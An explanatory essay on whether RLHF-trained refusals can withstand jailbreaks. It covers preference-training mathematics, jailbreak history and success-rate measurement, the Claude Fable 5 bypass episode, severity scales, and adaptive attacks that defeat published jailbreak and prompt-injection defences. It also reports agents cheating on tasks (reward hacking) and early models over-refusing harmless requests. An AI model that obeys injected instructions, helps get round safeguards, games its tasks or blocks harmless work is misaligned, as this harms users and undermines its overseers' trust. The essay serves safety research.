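# Whether RLHF Can Produce Refusals That Withstand Attack

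## How preference training teaches refusals, and what a jailbreak is

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict the next word in a very large amount of text, much of it from the internet. Some of that text is harmful, and after this stage, called pretraining, a model will continue a dangerous document as readily as a harmless one. Developers therefore train it further, and the best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare the model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer. Developers then train the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Here, RLHF also includes versions in which an AI compares the answers. Refusal training is the part of this further training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an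 input that gets the model to help with such a request anyway.

People began jailbreaking ChatGPT as soon as it was released in late 2022, and attackers have kept finding new methods. Some researchers conclude that preference training cannot make refusals withstand deliberate attacks, while others think better training could fix the weaknesses. They disagree partly about what the training does to a model.

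### Training on comparisons

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard three-stage recipe, as used for OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to prompts. The team fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on these answers, using about 13,000 training prompts. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's own answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking yields a lot of data for the effort, since putting nine answers in order gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

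In the second stage the team trained a reward model on those comparisons. A reward model takes in a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and puts out a single number, $r(x,y)$. To get from "people preferred this one" to a number, it needs an assumption about how scores relate to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains it, each item has a hidden strength, and the choices that people make are a noisy reflection of those strengths. Write $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The probability that a person prefers the first is then

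$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

The probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ averaged over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the winner, $y_l$ is the loser and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a score difference into a probability. The trained model reproduces human judgements fairly well, but those judgements are inconsistent. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and Ouyang and colleagues found that reward models predicted the choices of contractors they had not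 learned from about 70% of the time.

The third stage is the reinforcement learning. The language model, which in this setting goes by the name of the policy and the symbol $\pi$, answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm (PPO, in InstructGPT's case) shifts the policy towards whatever scored well. Left to itself this goes wrong, because the reward model is reliable only on answers like those it learned from, and a policy under enough pressure will find odd answers that score highly for bad reasons. So the objective includes a penalty for moving away from the model as it stood after the first stage, the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the whole objective as

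$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $D$ is the collection of training prompts, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as their behavior diverges. $\beta$ sets how heavily that divergence is penalized.

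This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. (To see why, solve the formula for $r$ and substitute it into the objective. For each prompt, what remains is $\beta \log Z(x)$, which the policy cannot affect, minus $\beta$ times the divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, which is smallest when the two are equal.) In words, the trained policy is the original one with every answer's probability multiplied by the exponential of its reward over $\beta$. A large $\beta$ keeps the model close to where it started. A small one lets the reward dominate.

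Suppose the original model complies with a dangerous request 99 times in 100 and refuses once, and the reward model scores the refusal one point higher. With $\beta = 0.5$, the odds of refusing rise by a factor of about seven, and the model still complies 93% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000, and the model complies roughly once in 220 tries. With $\beta = 0.05$, it complies about once in five million. Only the ratio of reward to $\beta$ matters, so a value of $\beta$ means little unless we know how widely the rewards spread. As a practical example, *RLBFF* (2025), a paper on combining human feedback with checkable rewards, tried 0.01 and 0.05 when training its language model and did best with 0.01.

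However, the factor is never zero, so the trained model keeps some probability of giving any answer the original model could give. With a small $\beta$, that probability can be negligible. The reward $r$ matters more. If a dangerous question is worded so that the reward model scores refusing and complying equally, the factor is the same for both, and the ideal policy complies 99 times in 100, exactly as before training. A real network also only approximates this ideal policy on the prompts in $D$, and its behaviour on prompts unlike those depends on how well the training generalises.

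Rafailov and colleagues used the closed form to drop the separate reward model. They rewrote the reward in terms of the policy and fitted the policy directly to the human choices with a classification loss. Their method, DPO, targets the same optimum, so the formula's implications for refusals also apply to it.

### Where the refusals come from

No term in this mathematics represents harm, so refusals have to come from the data. InstructGPT's data did little to teach them, because its contractors prioritized helpfulness during training even when a user asked for something potentially harmful. Ouyang and colleagues deferred the design decisions that refusals would require, and asked for harmlessness to come first only in the final evaluations.

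A month later the AI company Anthropic published a version with refusals built in. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected two sets of comparisons. In the first, crowdworkers asked the model for ordinary help and picked the better of two answers at each turn. In the second, they attacked the model, which is called red-teaming. They tried to get it to use toxic language or help plan a bank robbery, for example, and picked the *more harmful* answer. Training then treated the other answer as the better one. The core dataset held 44,000 comparisons of the first kind and 42,000 of the second.

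A reward model trained on only one of the two sets did much worse than chance on the other, so it had learned roughly the opposite preferences. A reward model trained on a mixture could favour helpful answers to ordinary requests and polite refusals of harmful ones. Language models trained against it were much less harmful than models trained for helpfulness alone, which were far easier to red-team. This comparison is good evidence that preference training produces refusals, but weaker evidence about how well they withstand attack. Workers always steered towards the worse answer, so the data covered bad behaviour thoroughly but contained fewer examples of good answers under attack. Bai and colleagues themselves thought this choice far from ideal. The last batch of data, gathered over about five weeks from models updated weekly, contained 22,000 helpfulness comparisons and no red-teaming.

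Before the end of 2022, Anthropic had removed people from harm labelling. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it 182,831 prompts designed to elicit harm. People had written 42,496 of the prompts, and a language model had written the rest. The helpful model answered each prompt, criticised its answer using a written principle, and rewrote it. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers instead of human demonstrations. Next, a language model was given two answers to a harmful prompt and one of 16 principles, drawn at random, and judged which answer was less harmful. The researchers trained the reward model on 182,831 of these machine judgements of harm and 135,296 human judgements of helpfulness, then ran reinforcement learning as usual.

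Crowdworkers rated the resulting models as less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human harm labels. The new models were also less evasive. The earlier assistant had often shut down conversations on sensitive subjects because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive responses to harmful prompts in the preference data. This was an early case of over-refusal, the blocking of harmless requests. Training on AI feedback could also go wrong, as models trained too long became overly harsh and added stock reassurances to most of their replies to hostile prompts.

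The core of the method has changed little since. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) describes the same stages and objective as the standard method, and adds that it does not fully prevent unsafe answers. One of the paper's criticisms is that a comparison can show that one answer is worse than another, but not that either is unacceptable. In a variant that uses a separate model to score harm, two harmless answers must still be ranked against each other, and the one ranked worse can get a score that marks it as unsafe.

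### Jailbreaks, success rates and access

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives a definition of a jailbreak attack that fits most later work. The attacker takes a prompt asking for something the model was trained to refuse and submits a modified version, hoping to get an on-topic answer to the original. The attack may be adaptive, meaning that the attacker chooses the next modification after seeing how the model or defence responded to earlier ones. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer as a success, whatever its quality, so a success shows that the refusal failed but not that the answer was correct or more useful to the attacker than a search engine or another available tool.

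The usual measure is the attack success rate. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) break it into parts: a set of harmful requests, a method for transforming them, a target system with particular settings, and a human or automatic judge that decides whether each response counts as a successful attack. Two published rates are comparable only if, given these parts, they measure the same thing, and Chouldechova and colleagues argue that rates in well-cited studies often do not.

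The way a study counts repeated attempts can greatly change its results. Some studies report the share of single attempts that succeed. Others let the attacker try many times and count a request as broken if at least one attempt succeeds. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the first method gives 1% and the second, with a hundred attempts per request, gives about 63% for the same model. The first figure is closer to the risk from a casual attacker, and the second is closer to the risk from a patient one who can recognise a good answer.

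The judge matters about as much. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026) includes a test in which the attacker uses no clever prompt and just asks the same harmful question repeatedly. The attack succeeded on 100% of requests when the check looked only for stock refusal phrases. The rate fell to 50% when a language model graded the content of the answers, and to 42% in an informal reading by hand. Checking only for refusal phrases can therefore inflate benchmark results, but even the lower rates are worrying if they hold up. The study doesn't settle how many of the remaining successes are harmful answers that training made rarer but didn't remove, and how many are incoherent text that the grader wrongly counted.

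Attackers also differ in how much access they have. Those with the least access have only a chat window. Wei and colleagues assumed this setting, in which the attacker sees replies but cannot alter the conversation's history or the hidden instructions that the operator places before it. A programming interface, or API, usually gives more access. Attackers can use software to send thousands of queries through it, and they can often write the hidden instructions and change settings such as how random the answers are. Some APIs also let customers fine-tune the model on their own data. An attacker with the model's full weights, or parameters, can compute exactly how each change to an input affects the output, and can retrain the model. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, because its weights can be downloaded. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the general security terms "black-box"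 for attackers who can only send queries and "white-box" for those who know the model's architecture and parameters.

### From hand-written prompts to automated search

Hobbyists on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites wrote the first jailbreaks. They wrote elaborate role plays and imaginary scenarios, posted the ones that worked, and improved one another's efforts. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 such prompts from 14 sources, dated between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from 803 accounts. Most accounts posted only one, but 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. The prompts were long, averaging 555 tokens (words or pieces of words).

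Shen and colleagues then tried the prompts on six models with questions from 13 forbidden areas. The models trained with RLHF resisted direct questions, while Dolly, an early open model without RLHF, answered 86% of them with no jailbreak. The training clearly had an effect on direct questions, but it did much less against the jailbreak prompts. The best five succeeded in about 95% of attempts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and one of them had been public for more than 240 days. OpenAI responded, and on the version of ChatGPT released in November 2023, most of the collected prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time. However, rewording the strongest prompts raised their success rate from 48% to as much as 86%. Three separate filters of the period also helped little, and the best of them lowered success rates by nine percentage points.

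In July 2023, two papers turned jailbreaking from a hobby into a research field. In one, Wei and colleagues proposed that jailbreaks exploit two general weaknesses of safety training, and used those weaknesses to design new attacks on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The attacks succeeded on over 96% of the harmful requests tested, including all 32 that were adapted from the developers' own red-teaming and that earlier safety work had targeted.

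The second paper, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), automated the writing of jailbreaks. A computer searched for a string of characters that would make a model comply when added after a harmful request. Earlier attempts at automatic search had mostly failed on language models. This one obtained harmful behaviour on 99 of 100 test requests from Vicuna, an open model whose weights the search could use. The strings were universal, meaning that one string worked on many different requests. They also transferred to models whose weights the attackers had not seen. Strings found on open models succeeded on up to 84% of requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% to Google's PaLM 2 and 2.1% to Claude. Zou and colleagues suggest that the GPT models may have been more vulnerable because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's output, in which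 case the high figures partly reflect similarity between the models.

Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the success rates are weak evidence about current ones. The lasting change was in the effort an attack takes. A person skilled at role play can write a few prompts in an evening, while a search program can run all night, and an attacker can use one company's published weights to help attack another company's closed model.

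### The argument that strong alignment through RLHF is out of reach

The pessimistic case that grew out of this history has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Attacks beat current defences.
2. The cause lies in how refusal training works, and more care or more data of the same kind would not remove it.
3. The attackers' advantage will last.

*Therefore strong safety alignment through RLHF is out of reach.*

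The first premise is a measurement that has to be repeated for each generation of models. Researchers also have to identify what the attack defeated. Deployed systems now rely on safeguards beyond the trained model, including safety classifiers, which are separate models or probes that can block a response. A successful jailbreak of such a system shows that every layer failed. If an attack fails, the classifier may have stopped it, in which case the result is not evidence that RLHF worked.

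Wei and colleagues defended the second premise in 2023, arguing that jailbreaks may be inherent to existing safety training and that larger models alone would not fix them. *Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) went further and offered a proof that, under certain assumptions, jailbreaks cannot be prevented after preference training. One assumption is that the training leaves in place the harmful material a model learned in pretraining, which is roughly what the reweighting formula suggests. Yet the paper also proposes a small change to the RLHF objective and reports that it made models safer on two standard benchmarks. Pandit and colleagues likewise treat the problem as a defect in the objective that a better one can fix. A claim about existing methods leaves open whether new ones could work, but the conclusion needs a premise about RLHF in general.

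The main support for the third premise is an analogy with computer vision. Researchers have known for over a decade that tiny changes to an image can make a vision system misread it. Zou and colleagues point out that the best countermeasures are almost never used in practice, because they are slow, reduce accuracy on normal images, and usually protect against only a narrow class of attack. If language models follow the same course, attackers will stay ahead permanently. Zou's team thought this precedent was reason enough to consider wholesale alternatives, though they did not say that language models must follow it.

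The argument needs all three premises. Without the second, the first describes a series of failures that better training might end. Without the third, even a deep flaw might matter little once attacks became difficult enough. The evidence needed also depends on what "strong" means. The conclusion takes far less evidence to establish if a strong refusal is one that no input can overturn than if it is one that should take an expert weeks to overturn.

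## What "strong safety alignment" could mean

An attacker wants an answer to a harmful request $x$ and tries an attack $a$, such as a paragraph of role play or the output of a week-long automated search. The model gives a harmful answer with probability $p(a,x)$. Calling the model's refusals strong could mean any of four things.

1. Perfect refusal: $p(a,x)$ is zero, or negligibly small, for every attack and every harmful request.
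2. Low average failure: the average of $p(a,x)$ over some fixed collection of attacks and requests is small.
3. High attack cost: a universal jailbreak, here meaning a single attack that works on most harmful requests, costs more to find than attackers will pay.
4. Low uplift: attacks succeed, but the answers take an attacker little further than other available tools would.

A model that refused perfectly would meet all four standards, but an imperfect model can meet some and fail others. If one attack in a thousand always works and the rest never do, the average failure rate is only 0.1%, yet anyone who finds that attack can get the model to comply with any request. Another model might fail against half the attacks in a test and still do little damage, because it can't provide any dangerous information that isn't already in a library.

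### Perfect refusal, averages and cost

Perfect refusal is the easiest standard to judge, since no model is known to meet it. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines AI models, had jailbroken every system they tried. The formula for the ideal RLHF policy also suggests that RLHF can't meet this standard, because it never brings the probability of any answer to exactly zero. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic called full robustness to jailbreaks "probably impossible" for any AI model.

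If "strong" means perfect, it takes little argument to show that the pessimists are right, and a leading developer agrees with them. But this conclusion has limited value, because the standard doesn't distinguish a model that gives out an outdated hacking tip once in a million tries from one that will help anyone build a weapon.

Most public scoreboards measure average failure. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* records safety tests by Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI models. Its main figure for misuse is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The tests cover 54 models and use jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons. In November 2026, the rate on the chemical test was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

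An attack success rate of 1.4% could mean that every attack works about once in 70 tries, so an attacker has to keep repeating it. It could also mean that one attack in 70 works every time and the others never do, so an attacker needs to find a working one only once. The average also depends on which attacks the testers chose, and real attackers don't pick theirs at random from a benchmark.

A model can also get a low rate by refusing everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), the launch article for an index published on December 1, accounts for this by measuring how often models answer harmless requests as well as how often they refuse harmful ones. One of the index's five tests checks whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. That is useful to a business choosing a model, but developers are most likely to have trained against common techniques.

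Measuring safety by the effort an attack takes is closer to how security engineers think about locks and safes. By this measure, the record is better than a 100% break rate suggests. Davies reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Seven hours would deter a casual attacker but not a paid team with a specific goal, so this standard is meaningful only if it specifies which attackers a model should withstand.

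The effort needed to find a universal jailbreak matters more than the effort needed to find a narrow one because an attacker can spread it over many questions. If the search takes time $C$ and the result answers $n$ questions, each answer takes $C/n$. Seven hours is a lot of work for one answer, but for a hundred answers it comes to about four minutes each. If the finder posts the technique online, the next attacker can use it with almost no effort.

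Unlike the other standards, low uplift depends on what is available elsewhere. Two models could have identical refusal training and failure rates, yet one could pass and the other fail because the second can do something that no other tool can. A failing model can also start to pass without being changed, once a competitor releases something equally capable.

### Reliable refusals and good values

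The phrase "safety alignment" also suggests something about a model's aims, which none of the four standards measures. A model with excellent aims can still help an attacker who lies to it. For example, companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and find weak points, and a tester and a criminal can send a model exactly the same words. If the model has only the text to go on, it must treat them alike, even if it aims to help the tester and stop the criminal.

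Anthropic ran into this problem when it published a list of the cybersecurity uses that Fable 5's safeguards should block. The list includes penetration testing and writing exploits, which are code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Security professionals do both every day. Anthropic wrote that the legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation, and that it expects to block such requests until it has better ways to limit access to known good actors. The model lacks this information about the user, and better values would not supply it.

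Reliable refusals are also weak evidence about why a model refuses, or about what it would do when a task has nothing to do with a forbidden topic. A model that refuses because it cares about the victims and one that refuses because refusals score well can give the same answer, and RLHF then gives both the same reward.

Testers have started to measure a model's own misconduct separately from its responses to harmful requests. Alongside its results for weapons requests, Gray Swan reports how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, which it calls reward hacking. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. Cheating on a task is very different from wanting to hurt people, but it is bad conduct that happened without a jailbreak and that a refusal test would not detect. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also treats model alignment and blocking safeguards as different tools, and human misuse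 and model misalignment as different dangers.

The argument over jailbreaks is about refusals. Even if no prompt could ever again get a harmful answer out of a model, we still would not know whether the model's aims were good.

### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 the choice between standards decided whether a leading AI model stayed on the market. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its safeguards.

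Researchers at Amazon found prompts that got around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one. After learning of the researchers' report, the US government issued an export-control directive on June 12. According to *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026), the directive cited national security powers and told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. This appears to have been the first time the US government forced a commercial AI product offline.

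Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model behind stronger safeguards. The government was presumably concerned that a prompt could remove those safeguards, which might give anyone with an account abilities that Anthropic had thought too dangerous to release widely. Three days after launch, officials had a report of a partial bypass, but it was still unclear how far the bypass went.

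Anthropic complied but called the order disproportionate. It argued that applying the same rule across the industry would halt every frontier model deployment. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* adds that chief executive Dario Amodei told senior officials in several calls that Amazon had found a narrow bypass, not a full jailbreak. A source familiar with the company told Fortune that Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had received no earlier warning of a national security threat.

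Over the next two weeks, Anthropic examined Amazon's evidence with Amazon and the government. Less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart.

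Anthropic also trained a new safety classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and sends blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, but raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic said that government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. According to the law firm Steptoe, Anthropic had agreed to look for security flaws in its own models, coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use.

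Fable 5 clearly did not refuse perfectly. Anthropic's objection to that standard is strong, because every known model would be recalled if one bypass were enough. The episode shows almost nothing about how often the model fails on average. One successful technique doesn't establish a failure rate, and the 99% figure describes that same technique after the company had built a defence against it.

The available evidence on attack cost favours Anthropic. At the end of June, the company knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. In July, the non-profit FAR.AI tested four models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Fable 5's safeguards held, while two competitors' safeguards were each broken for under $300. A narrow bypass of Fable 5 was found within days of its launch, but the standard concerns the cost of a broad one.

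The two sides' real disagreement was over uplift, and Anthropic's evidence on it is good but not conclusive. The tests tried weaker models on the particular flaws in Amazon's report, so they don't show how hard a flaw the same technique could have found in someone else's code. Anthropic also ran the tests itself and had a strong incentive to get its model back on sale. Five of the eight weaker models it names as reproducing the exploit were its own, so it was partly measuring uplift against products it had released itself.

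Anthropic classifies the reported bypasses as "minor" jailbreaks, which reach only requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. The exploit code fits that label awkwardly, because exploit development is on Anthropic's own list of high-risk uses it means to block. In that one case, the bypass counts as minor because other models would have done the same, so the label depends on the low-uplift standard. An official who thought Fable 5 should never write exploit code for strangers could accept all of Anthropic's test results and still call this a real failure.

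The affair is weaker evidence about RLHF than its fame suggests. Amazon's prompts got past a combination of refusal training and classifiers, and the fix was a new classifier. Anthropic's account doesn't show how the trained model would have done without the classifiers.

### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

The order and the objection to it exposed the lack of an agreed way to rate how bad a jailbreak is. Software security has had one for two decades. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10, and companies use the scores to decide what to fix first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from a newsletter for security practitioners, argues for something similar in AI. It assumes that jailbreaks will never go away entirely, so people need a common language for deciding which ones to deal with first.

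After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), a draft scale it had been developing with partners. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak gets a score on each of four axes.

| Axis | What raises the score | What lowers it |
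|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts | Existing tools can do the same, or an expert must sort good output from bad |
| Breadth | One technique works on many targets and kinds of attack | It works on a single vulnerability (score 0) |
| Ease of weaponisation | The model does most of the work, with little skilled prompting | Many retries and much skill at using language models |
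| Discoverability | The technique is public or very easy to find | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret (score 0) |

Capability gain is about whether the output would help someone who already knows how to attack computers, while ease of weaponisation is about how skilled the user must be at handling language models. A jailbreak could require an expert prompter and yield only beginner's material, or the reverse.

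Adding the four scores gives a provisional level. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, no matter how broad, easy or well known it is. Reviewers can raise the provisional level but never lower it. They might raise it because the output is alarming, because no fix is likely soon, or because the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with other open ones.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in very widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find the flaw when no other tool could, capability gain would have been high. A technique that found only this one flaw would score zero for breadth, which lowers the total. But reviewers could still treat the case as grave, because a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely deployed software is one of the draft's examples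 of a reason to raise the level. The same jailbreak today would make the model do the same thing, but every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so capability gain would be zero and the result would be CJS-0.

A CVSS base score describes the flaw itself, so Log4Shell still has the maximum score of 10 it received in 2021. The CJS scale describes what a jailbreak adds, which depends on what else is available. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's bypass would rate at or near the bottom of that scale.

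This is a sensible way to decide which report to handle first, but it has a weakness as a standard of safety. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, had already warned in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that measuring added risk against a moving baseline may allow "risk creep". If ten companies in turn each release a model slightly more dangerous than the last, all ten pass because each adds little to the risk from models already available. Yet the tenth may be far more dangerous than anything that existed before the first. A fixed baseline would catch this, but it could hold back careful developers while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. The Forum called the choice of baseline an open question.

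A shared scale also leaves open who does the scoring. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, by Adam Gleave and co-authors, draws on Gleave's experience as head of FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. He found that the companies listen to reports but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for updating safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. Capability gain is the axis most open to such disputes, and a zero on it determines the whole score.

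In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as CVSS-style, with grades for capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These closely match Anthropic's axes of capability gain, breadth and ease of weaponisation. The industry's proposals therefore use much the same criteria for how serious a jailbreak is, and average success rate is not one of them.

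### How much ability survives a jailbreak

Besides the existence of other tools, uplift could be low because jailbreaking might make a model's answers worse. Many jailbreaks hide the request in role play or a cipher, which the model has to work through while answering. Researchers call this loss of quality a jailbreak tax. If the loss were large, an attacker who jailbroke a very capable model would get only mediocre help.

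Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured the tax on five Claude models. The team, at Anthropic, gathered 28 jailbreaks from its bug bounty programme, from expert red-teamers and from published research. Nineteen used ciphers. It applied them to harmless multiple-choice questions from five science benchmarks, mostly in biology, so that a lower score would reflect lost ability and not a refusal. For each jailbreak the researchers tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. The tax is the share of normal accuracy that disappears:

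$$\text{tax} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy under the jailbreak}}{\text{normal accuracy}}$$

Accuracy fell by an average of 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort.

| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Sonnet 4.5, normal | Opus 4.6 (max), normal | Opus 4.6 (max), jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6 | 39.1 | 74.2 | 92.4 | 87.3 |
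| WMDP Bio (biology knowledge) | 82.2 | 55.1 | 86.4 | 89.9 | 87.8 |
| VCT Text (virology) | 47.9 | 32.7 | 61.5 | 71.9 | 67.4 |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7 | 37.5 | 62.0 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| CloningScenarios (gene cloning) | 57.6 | 39.7 | 66.7 | 97.0 | 73.2 |

The jailbroken Opus 4.6 beat Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on all five benchmarks, including by 13 percentage points on GPQA Diamond. An attacker who could freely use a model like Sonnet 4.5 would therefore still have gained by jailbreaking Opus 4.6. The jailbroken Opus 4.6 lost about a quarter of its accuracy on gene cloning, but its other losses were small.

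Much of the difference between models comes from how well they decode the disguised question. In the transcripts the researchers read, success at decoding the question correlated closely with success at answering it, and Opus 4.5 could decode ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Longer disguises also reduced performance more. Performance tended to fall more on tasks that needed several steps of reasoning than on factual recall, though Zhu and colleagues treat that pattern as suggestive because they used only five benchmarks.

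An average over 28 jailbreaks probably overstates how much accuracy a serious attacker would lose, since they can pick the best one. Most of the 28 could not get past Anthropic's current classifiers. An automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking got past them most reliably, and it reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 at maximum effort by just 2%. On 25 harmful biology prompts, it evaded the classifier 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. Those models predate Fable 5, but the result is a reminder that a universal jailbreak can still be found for a model that has no known one.

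Put the two parts of uplift together. If $c$ is what a model can do normally, $\tau$ is the jailbreak tax and $b$ is what the attacker's next-best tool can do, then the gain from a successful jailbreak is roughly

$$u = (1-\tau)\,c - b$$

Better models raise $c$ and, on this evidence, lower $\tau$. Competitors' releases raise $b$. Refusal training is designed to increase the effort needed to find a jailbreak, not to change any of these three quantities. A developer with the most capable model on the market can't count on low uplift if a broad jailbreak succeeds, so it has to rely on making one hard to find.

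The study's limits could make its numbers too high or too low. It covers one company's models, and it assumes that ability on harmless questions carries over to harmful ones. The largest doubt concerns long tasks in which a model works as an agent, using tools and handing parts of the job to copies of itself. In a preliminary experiment, the team ran nine of the jailbreaks on 30 such biology tasks, using a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training. Scores fell by 40% on average, compared with 8% to 15% for Opus 4.6 on the single questions. However, one of the nine jailbreaks lowered scores by only 1.7%, and the researchers had adapted all of them from attacks meant for a single exchange. A jailbreak designed for agents from the start might lower scores much less.

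## What tests of defences and deployed models show

The pessimistic argument starts from the testable claim that attacks beat current defences. Some researchers have tested it by breaking their colleagues' published defences one at a time. Others have attacked commercial models, along with any safeguards the companies run around them. The results range from 100% success to no successes in 1,500 tries. Much of that range comes from how hard the testers tried and what they counted, but some models are also far harder to break than others.

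### Published defences

Papers that propose a defence usually report that it blocks almost all of a collection of known jailbreaks. But these attacks are static, meaning that someone wrote them before the defence existed and they don't change when they fail. In 2024 Nathaniel Li and colleagues had people attack several defended models in multi-turn conversations, and the attackers succeeded on more than 70% of the test requests. The usual automated, single-message attacks had succeeded less than 10% of the time.

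A year later, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the team, which included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, achieved rates above 90% against most of the 12. It used no fundamentally new attack. Its programs proposed candidate attacks, scored the target's responses and built the next batch from the promising candidates. One version trained a language model to write better attacks, and another used a genetic algorithm. The team also held an online contest with more than 500 human attackers.

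Only two of the 12 defences were meant mainly for jailbreaks. The other ten were meant for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file, and a model working for the victim reads and obeys them. The hidden instruction may be an ordinary one, such as deleting a file, so training a model to refuse dangerous topics does not teach it to refuse the instruction.

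| Type of defence | Success against jailbreak defences | Success against prompt-injection defences |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | RPO: 98% | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching: above 95% |
| Further training | Circuit Breakers: 100% | StruQ: every case tested; MetaSecAlign: 96% |
| Separate detectors | None tested | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor: above 90%; PIGuard: 71% |
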